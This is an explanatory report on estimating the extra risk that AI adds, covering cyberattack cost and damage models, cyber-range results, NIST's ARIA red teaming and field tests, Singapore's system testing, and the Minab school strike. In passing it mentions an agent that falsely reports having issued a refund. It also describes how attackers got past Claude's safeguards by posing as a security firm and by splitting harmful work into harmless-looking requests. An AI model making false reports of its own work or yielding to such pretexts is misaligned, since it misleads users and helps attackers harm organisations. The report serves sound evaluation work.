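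Romero-Severson and colleagues also think that trials are too slow to repeat for every release. They suggest that researchers record exactly where novices get stuck in a large trial, recreate those moments in text, video and audio, and test each new model on them. This would focus the test on the problems that held novices back in the lab, including some that expert-written questions leave out. It still wouldn't measure whether a novice can follow the model's advice.

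The results for the control group should stay useful longer than those for the models. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about what novices could do with only the internet. Later researchers can use the control group's 6.6% success rate to decide how many people to recruit. If they expect models to double that rate, they need about 350 people in each group instead of 75.

The plan for a trial every six months also depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. But a company can't take back the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once it has published them.

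## Cyberattacks: adding up a model's effect on each step

Researchers can't run trials of real cyberattacks as they can with novices in a laboratory, so they mostly divide an attack into stages, judge how much a model helps with each, and work out the effect on the whole attack.

The Cyberattack Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. Attackers study the target (reconnaissance), prepare their tools (weaponization), get them to the target (delivery) and use a weakness to run them (exploitation). They then set up lasting access (installation), control the compromised system remotely (command and control) and carry out their goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). An attack is therefore a pipeline, and if every stage is essential, the attack succeeds only when all the stages succeed, as with an AND gate in a fault tree.

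### Which stages cost attackers most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is that AI will make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They want to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

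To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving over 20 countries, together with Google's records of past incidents. They chose seven kinds, including phishing, malware and floods of traffic that knock a website offline.

Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each stage, they judged how many days a typical Google expert would need without AI and how much the equipment would cost. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

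| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its stages, so the most AI could save at any stage is that stage's share of the total. A model that made weaponization free would cut the cost of the average attack by 36%, but one that made installation free would cut it by only 3%, however well it scored on a test of that skill.

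The shares are rough, because one or two experts made the estimates for each attack, and a single case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the figure for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%. The estimates may also leave out some of the cost of devising an attack, because they measure the cost of repeating a known one. Still, the ranking gives evaluators a reason to test some skills before others.

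Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: 2 of 2 trivial, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often failed because it made simple syntax errors or kept trying small variations on a generic approach.

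The model's success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so the last two seem to rest on one success each. Rodriguez and colleagues say that avoiding detection, the model's best skill, matters mainly during installation and command and control, the two cheapest stages in their survey. They concluded that AI at the time mostly increased attackers' speed and scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

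Their framework calls for tests that compare the model's time and success with those of people without AI, and for a score that combines the savings. But they published success rates and a heat map of potential savings, so estimating the overall saving is still a matter of judgement. A 30% success rate doesn't mean a 30% saving, because an attacker also has to spend time finding out which of the model's attempts failed.

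Google later used part of the framework in its own safety decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one of Google's models was tested on eight challenges covering four key skills. The model crossed an early-warning threshold for helping attackers, but not the critical level.

The finding about what models can do is now badly out of date. No model could complete the expert-level challenges set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The cost shares should stay accurate for longer, because they describe attacks made without AI. The Forum also advises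 companies to look for the bottlenecks where a model would help attackers most.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

A lower cost per attack doesn't say how much more damage attackers will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate that. The project, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, applies the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each risk model has the same form:

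$$R = N \times A \times P \times D \qquad P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

$R$ is the expected damage per year, $N$ the number of groups making this kind of attack, $A$ the number of attempts each makes per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage when it does. Each $p_i$ is the chance that an attacker who has got through the previous step gets through step $i$. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour than the seven-stage chain.

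The scenario they publish in full is ransomware against small firms, those with roughly 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks into a firm's network, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands payment. The baseline assumes that the gang gets no useful help from AI. Nine of the steps can fail, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, and together they give the gang a 6.4% chance per attempt:

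$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

Much of this baseline is educated guesswork, because criminals don't report their failed attacks. The researchers estimated the number of gangs by starting from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, then multiplying by the estimated shares that are the right size, attack small firms, both steal and encrypt data, and break in the way the scenario assumes. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimated a gang's yearly attempts in three ways, getting 150 from its working hours, 350 from counts of past victims and 400 from how often it would need to succeed to stay motivated, and they chose 200.

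The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark connects a score to a concrete threat, such as an autonomous ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues therefore asked nine cybersecurity experts to make that connection. They showed the experts tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each task, the experts estimated how many gangs there would be, and how often each step would succeed, if the best available model could solve that task and every easier one. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them.

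The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and they did the same for the ransomware scenario for comparison. Finally, a computer drew values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times and calculated the damage for each draw.

The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The right-hand column is based on the imaginary experts' estimates for the best AI of October 2025. Its last three values come from multiplying or combining the experts' most likely values, using the same simple method Murray and colleagues used for the baseline.

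| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Damage per year | $102 million | $255 million |

### Gains that multiply and gains that disappear

In the ransomware scenario, the model makes each step at most about 20% more likely to succeed, but the chance of completing all of them rises by about 70%. With slightly more gangs, attempts and damage per attack, total yearly damage grows two and a half times. An evaluator who looked at each step separately could reasonably have called each gain minor.

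The simple multiplication probably overstates the increase. For several steps, the imaginary experts raised the most likely value but also lowered the bottom of the range. For example, at the step where the gang runs its software on the victim's machines, the bottom fell from 20% to 10%. Lowering the bottom pulls the average down, and Murray and colleagues calculate uplift by comparing averages.

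A big improvement at one step can also add very little damage. Gangs already succeed at gathering the victim's data 90% of the time, so a model that made this step infallible would raise the yearly damage by only 11%. They succeed at running their software half the time, so perfecting that step would double the damage. Whatever a model scores on a test of the skill, it can multiply the damage by at most $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the gangs' current success rate at that step.

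Time also limits how many attacks a gang can attempt. Murray and colleagues used the days of work per attempt to calculate that the six gang members who carry out attacks could manage six attempts a week. They then halved that to three because a gang of ten would struggle to coordinate six. If coordination is the limit, a model that halves the hands-on work might not increase the number of attempts.

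Suppose instead that working time is the limit, and that an attempt takes five days, one to choose the victim and four inside the network (this split is invented). A model that chooses victims ten times faster cuts the total to 4.1 days, so the gang can make 22% more attempts. If the model also does the work inside the network ten times faster, the gang can make ten times as many attempts as it could without the model. Choosing victims faster therefore helps the gang much more when the work inside the network is also faster.

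Extrapolating from small effects is risky. In the scenario of attacks on large infrastructure, the imaginary experts thought that current AI could not help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits required. They expected that to change once a model could solve all the benchmark tasks. A model could improve at everything else for years with little effect on the damage, and then a modest further improvement could increase the damage greatly.

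Murray and colleagues also divide the increase in damage among the four quantities, using Shapley values. These come from game theory and share out a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. Because the formula is a product, the researchers apply them to logarithms, and each quantity's share becomes

$$\frac{\ln(\text{value with AI}/\text{value without AI})}{\text{sum of the same term for all four quantities}}$$

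The sum uses absolute values in case a quantity falls. If AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the damage per attack, total damage would rise eightfold, and attempts would account for one-third of the increase and damage per attack for two-thirds. These shares add up to 100%, unlike the Fussell-Vesely shares for a needless evacuation. They show how AI raises total damage, which is useful for choosing defences, but they don't assign blame between the model and the gang that used it. None of the four quantities contributed the most in all nine scenarios.

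### How far to trust the totals

In the full simulation, yearly damage from ransomware against small firms, with the AI of October 2025, ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion, and the most common result was $103 million. The baseline of $102 million is a simple product, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI had no effect. A fairer comparison is between two results from the same simulation. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most common result was $196 million, nearly twice the figure for the AI of October 2025.

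The human experts expected much larger increases than the imaginary experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each step, but the imaginary experts' figures for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Nobody knows which group is right. The human experts' answers weren't consistent either. One estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

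In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large firms, current AI reduces the estimated damage. The imaginary experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that these experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. At least part of the reduction therefore looks like a side effect of the method.

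The scores are sometimes only loosely related to the step they are used to predict. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the researchers used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to predict how well AI would help a gang negotiate a ransom. They acknowledge that Cybench is a poor fit for this step.

They also leave out any response by defenders and assume that attackers can use everything the model is capable of. Safeguards that kept the model from half of the gangs would roughly halve the marginal risk, the extra $153 million in the table, and leave the $102 million of baseline damage unchanged.

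Murray and colleagues advise against using their totals to make decisions. That seems right, and it applies to the ranking of scenarios too, since the imaginary experts' habits affected some scenarios more than others. The breakdown is more useful because someone who thinks $102 million is absurd can dispute the 200 attempts or the 50% and propose a better number.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

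AISI has a model attempt an entire attack instead of multiplying estimates. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for this purpose. One, called The Last Ones, represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

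Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. AISI's results from May 2026 reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. They also reported that this version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

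In a long chain, small differences in reliability matter enormously. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4% to finish six in ten. A test of single skills would barely distinguish the two. (With ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance.)

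Completing a range is better evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack than a product of estimated probabilities for each step, because the model has to use what it learned at one step in the next and recover from its own mistakes. The result depends on how much computing the testers allow. Mythos Preview did better with more computing, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The Google DeepMind tests limited Gemini to 30 commands, which would have been too few for a 32-step attack even if each step took only one command.

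The ranges are easier than real targets. The networks are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and the testers tell it what to do. But in the ransomware scenario, 40% of gangs' attempts to get in fail, and antivirus software and alert staff can still stop a gang that gets in. So a success rate of 6 in 10 on a range can't replace the 6.4% in the formula.

These tests don't measure uplift either. They are unusually demanding tests of the model's standalone capability, with no comparison group of attackers working without it, and the 20 hours is only an estimate of human effort. Their results can still be used to correct the risk models. Murray and colleagues put the AI of October 2025 at about 55% of Cybench, and a model has since solved all of it, so on that benchmark a real model now matches the hypothetical AI in their higher estimate.

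The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the newest models have also saturated AISI's test environment, and have improved so much faster than earlier trends that forecasts are unreliable. By July 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* was describing the same problem across the industry, and US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

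### A real campaign, without a baseline

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described real attacks that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers breached a small number of the targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

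This is strong evidence that capable attackers find such AI models useful, and some evidence against the risk model in which AI reduces the damage from state espionage. It does not refute that risk model, which concerns the most capable states, because nobody knows what this group would have achieved without Claude. A well-funded state group has its own experts, who might have breached the same organisations more slowly.

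The 80% to 90% is the model's share of the work, not its share of the harm. If the remaining 10% to 20% included decisions that only the human operators could make, the attacks would also have failed without the operators. The figure is more useful for estimating throughput. If the operators' time was the bottleneck and they now had to do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. Whether they did would depend on how many targets they wanted and how much time they spent checking the model's results.

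Anthropic could study the requests sent to its own model, but it probably couldn't see everything the attackers did elsewhere. The requests could also be misleading, because the attackers pretended to be a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, which got them past Claude's safeguards. More generally, people can split a harmful task among several models, or into requests that each look harmless, so testing each model or request by itself may miss the harm.

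## NIST's ARIA pilot: three kinds of test on the same applications

Bean and colleagues tested medical chatbots by themselves and then with users. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a similar comparison in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST put the same applications through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming by attackers, and field testing, in which people use an application much as they would in everyday life. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

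### Harmless stand-ins for harmful failures

NIST would not use real personal data in its tests, so it designed scenarios in which a harmless failure stands in for a serious one. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out what an application may and may not do in each:

| Scenario | Permitted | Prohibited | Stands in for |
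|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Anything about a series that doesn't spoil it | Plot twists, endings | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Food advice that meets the user's requirements | Advice that breaks them, such as a recipe with an allergen | Worse performance for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Factual travel information | False travel information, stated confidently | Invented facts in general |

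An application violates its guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so a TV chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk about television.

The weakness of using sitcom plots as stand-ins is the assumption that a chatbot protects a plot twist the way it would protect a medical record. Developers train models extensively to refuse dangerous requests, but the protection for sitcom plots probably came mostly from what each team added for the pilot. The results may therefore reflect those additions more than the models' own safeguards.

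### Scripts, attackers and volunteers

Model testing used few prompts. The scripts NIST (2025) published contain three for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. Most of the Meal Planner prompts ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs under some condition, such as a $50 budget or a nut allergy. Schwartz and colleagues kept this step small on purpose. They assumed that developers had already tested their applications thoroughly, and they wanted only to confirm that each one worked as claimed.

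The 51 red teamers tried to break the guardrails in either direction, then reported how many attacks they tried and how many worked. The 19 field testers had ordinary goals, such as planning a meal around their own diet, and could chat for as long as they liked. Afterwards they rated the application and said how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the series or take the trip.

The plan called for the field testers to be federal government volunteers, who may not resemble the public. The test also recorded what people intended to do without requiring them to do it, and intentions are only a rough guide to reliance.

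### How conversations became scores

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, answering questions that included whether the application had violated its guardrail. In NIST's uncalibrated labels, 185 of the 630 clear answers to that question were "yes", or 29%. In a smaller set of calibrated labels (calibration aims to get annotators to apply the criteria in the same way), 49 of 267 were "yes", or 18%. Both sets include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause violations, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary users.

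NIST then converted the labels and the testers' questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined these scores in what they call a measurement tree. Starting from individual answers, the tree averages scores for each question, then for each source (annotators or testers), then for each kind of test, though it uses medians at some steps for field testing. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores, so better results in the other tests can't offset a bad one.

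The tree's main advantage is that a reader who distrusts the overall score can trace it to the questions behind it. The pilot's results show why this is needed.

### One meal planner, three verdicts

NIST published example scores for three applications:

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV chatbot | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
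| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. NIST warns against comparing the applications, since each has a different model and task, and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. Comparing one application's scores across the three tests is more reasonable, though still rough.

The meal planner looks barely usable in model testing alone, but it scored much better in red teaming and field testing. Model testing gave it 9.00 for not operating as claimed and 7.00 for responses that didn't reflect the query. On the same two questions, annotators gave the red teamers' conversations 3.15 and 3.05, and the field testers' conversations 1.88 and 2.92. The field testers themselves were fairly happy with it, rating it only 1.67 for unhelpfulness.

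Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model performs poorly on single automated prompts, or that the prompts didn't resemble real requests. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because annotators also judged the field conversations much better. On the five questions that annotators answered for all three tests, the average falls from 6.30 in model testing to 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing.

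The other two explanations are more plausible. Two of the eight scripted prompts begin with "Actually, this is what I meant", which would confuse any chatbot that hadn't seen the earlier messages. Chance may also have played a part, since Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores come from small samples. Of the three overall scores, the meal planner's 6.30 therefore has the least evidence behind it, because the tree takes the worst result however few conversations produced it.

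All three applications violated their guardrails in all three kinds of test. Red teaming always produced a higher violation score than field testing, as expected, since red teamers try to cause violations. The difference was smallest for the travel planner (3.87 against 3.42), perhaps because a chatbot will invent facts without provocation.

The TV chatbot's poor result in field testing came from the testers' own ratings. They scored it 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0.0 for revealing spoilers. Annotators gave the same conversations a violation score of 3.26. Either the testers didn't recognise spoilers, or the chatbot violated its guardrail by withholding information it should have shared. The complaints about incompleteness fit the second explanation, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

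Some of the scores probably depend little on the applications themselves. For low-value information, all three applications scored exactly 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three chatbots doing different jobs are unlikely to be that similar. This category had only 65 annotations, so the scores may mostly reflect how NIST processed them.

### What a successful attack proves

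A successful attack proves that a system can fail, and the transcript usually shows how. If a meal planner recommends nuts to someone who has declared an allergy, developers can see which messages led to the mistake and try to prevent a repeat. Red teamers may also find failures that nobody had thought to test for. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that later evaluations can examine such findings (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

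Red teaming supplies only part of what determines how often a system fails. The share of all conversations that go wrong is

$$F = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

where $a$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $s$ the share of attacks that succeed, and $f$ the share of ordinary conversations that fail. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 40% of attacks succeed and 1% of ordinary conversations fail (invented figures). Then about 1.04% of conversations go wrong, and attacks account for only about 4% of those failures. Red teaming can estimate $s$, at least for attackers as skilled as the testers. Field testing can estimate $f$, and someone has to monitor the deployed system to find $a$.

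This doesn't make attacks unimportant. A stolen medical record may do more harm than a hundred bad recipes, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

With $s$ at 5%, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 92%. A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts.

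Field testing needs many conversations to rule out rare failures. If 19 people each had one conversation and none went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Schwartz and colleagues expected a full-scale ARIA to have thousands of field testers. With 3,000 conversations and no failures, that upper limit would fall to 0.1%, which is useful for a meal planner but still too high for some systems.

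### The swap test

ARIA's published scores also can't show how much of a failure is due to the model. The three example applications differ in more than their models. With seven applications across three scenarios, some must have shared a scenario, but each team chose its own model, instructions and safeguards, any of which could explain a difference between two applications.

Testers could separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the system by replacing only the model and running the same attacks again. ARIA already had much of what this swap test requires: a common interface, sessions that testers could reset, and a rule that every team describe its base model and safeguards.

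It helps to swap the safeguards too. Imagine a meal planner with a filter that checks recipes for allergens, and 100 attacks that testers run on every combination:

| Successful attacks out of 100 | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 10 |
| New model | 20 | 8 |

The new model prevents 20 successful attacks without the filter and two with it. Both figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to upgrade the model in the finished product needs the second. To divide the whole drop from 40 successful attacks to 8 between the model and the filter, an evaluator could use the Shapley values from the cyberattack models, which average each change's effect over both orders of making the changes. That would credit the model with 11 of the 32 prevented attacks and the filter with 21.

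The difference between 10 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Because testers ran the same attacks on both models, the comparison depends on how many attacks worked on one model but not the other. If six worked only on the old model and four only on the new one, the evidence for any difference is very weak. The same model also gives different answers to the same prompt, so testers should run each attack several times.

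There are several ways to get a misleading result:

- Red teamers developed their attacks against the old model, which makes the new one look safer than it is. They need the same amount of time to attack the new model.
- In a long conversation, each message responds to the chatbot's last reply, so replaying the old messages soon produces nonsense. It's better to assign red teamers to a model at random, without telling them which one they have.
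- The developer may have tuned the instructions and filters to the old model. A new model can do badly for that reason alone, much as a detector can do badly with the wrong planner.
- If an attack works on both models, the surroundings may be at fault, but the models may also share a weakness. Changing the safeguards helps to tell these apart.

Even a perfect swap test only compares one model with another, so it measures the marginal risk of an upgrade. To measure the marginal risk of having a model at all, testers would need to include whatever people used before, such as a recipe website with an allergen filter. Some attacks on a chatbot have no equivalent on such a website.

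NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. Anyone who follows it could add a second model to each application with fairly little extra work, since the scenarios, testers and annotators would already be in place.

### Singapore's tests of products in use

Outside testers often can't change the model in someone else's product, but they may still be able to trace a failure through its components. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a system that leaks data. Testers check whether the data escapes when the system uses a tool or when it writes its final answer, so the developer knows whether to fix the tool's safeguards, the output filter, the instructions or all of them. Locating the leak this way doesn't establish whether a better model would have prevented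 it.

The guidance's main point is that the same weakness causes different harms in different systems. A general-purpose model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to payments might issue the wrong refund, or say it has issued one when it hasn't. A test of the model's factual knowledge would be a poor guide to the last of these, and Singapore AISI recommends checking an agent's claims against what it actually did.

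Tests should also resemble the system's actual work. For a system that writes medical documentation, Singapore AISI would use summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients rather than multiple-choice questions. The right measure depends on the system's purpose. A hiring tool may need high recall to avoid missing good candidates, while a content moderation tool may need high precision. Testers should access the system the way its users do, with the same filters, memory and tools, but in an isolated copy where mistakes can't affect real customers.

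The guidance suggests two kinds of threshold for deciding whether a system is good enough. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and developers must fix them and test again. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. The comparison with people comes closest to measuring marginal risk, if they work under realistic conditions.

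Some of this advice draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. IMDA reported that the pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were already using generative AI. The firms tested the applications rather than the underlying models, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

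EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This makes such tests hard to run cheaply. Singapore AISI's guidance gives part of the reason experts are needed. A language model that grades the answers may give different grades on different runs, and it may share the biases of the system it is grading. A shared bias can cause both to fail in the same way, and more automated grading won't reveal it.

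The pilot led to a voluntary starter kit for testing applications, which initially covered four risks: made-up content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). A permanent successor has matched companies with testers since July 2025 (OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* entry, 2026). Singapore AISI still lists comparability as an unsolved problem. A test designed around one company's refund policy reveals little about another company's chatbot, even if both use the same model.

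## The Minab school strike: tracing AI's part in a targeting error

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles that were almost certainly American hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The US military was using AI to plan its strikes, and critics soon asked whether AI had picked the school. Unlike NIST's pilot, which used recipes and sitcom plots so that a failure would hurt nobody, this case involves real deaths, which have to be traced back through a pipeline whose records are mostly secret.

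### What Maven and Claude do

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by training image-recognition models on drone footage. Google, its first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The program can also suggest targets, help rank them, and help choose munitions.

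The published accuracy figures for Maven's image-recognition models are poor, but they are old and have little to do with Minab. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These figures measure how well a model identifies objects in images, whereas the mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for. Even a model that recognised every object would not have corrected the building's database entry.

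Accounts of what Claude does in Maven conflict. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours.

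The accounts may conflict partly because "suggesting a target" could mean either finding an unknown site or moving a site up a list that people drew up years ago. None of these accounts traces the Minab target to a particular language model.

### From an old record to a missile

Named officials have confirmed very little, so most of the sequence of events comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published a detailed investigation in September 2026, based on accounts from Pentagon officials familiar with the internal inquiry. Kalinin (2026) summarises it in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("Failure of intelligence and technology") for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. In the list below, "official" marks what US officials have said publicly.

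1. The record went out of date. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Images from three years later showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The US target database still listed the school as part of the Guard's facility. Status: unnamed sources for the database entry.
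2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that had no connection to the target database. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg both reported this. Status: unnamed sources.
3. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). CNN heard this from two people briefed on the inquiry's early findings, in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Status: unnamed sources.
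4. Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, as Egypt Independent reported. Status: unnamed sources.
5. Maven recommended the site as a target, according to Bloomberg's reporting in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Status: disputed. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not independently select targets, and Albergotti's sources think the base was on a list that people had compiled over decades.
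6. Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team checked the site. The Pentagon had cut such teams by about 90%, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one (Bloomberg, in Kalinin's summary). Status: unnamed sources.
7. A person approved the strike. Pentagon officials say that human commanders make every such decision. The retired general David Petraeus believes that this happened here too, but he was giving an opinion. Status: official as a general rule, unconfirmed for this strike.
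8. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. Bloomberg counted two and Just Security describes at least three strikes. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, as reported in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Status: official, as far as that one word goes.

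The Pentagon's inquiry could settle several of these points. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. On 19 May, Cooper said that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a clip posted by Rupar (2026) that it was still going on. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. There was no sign of the report by early December.

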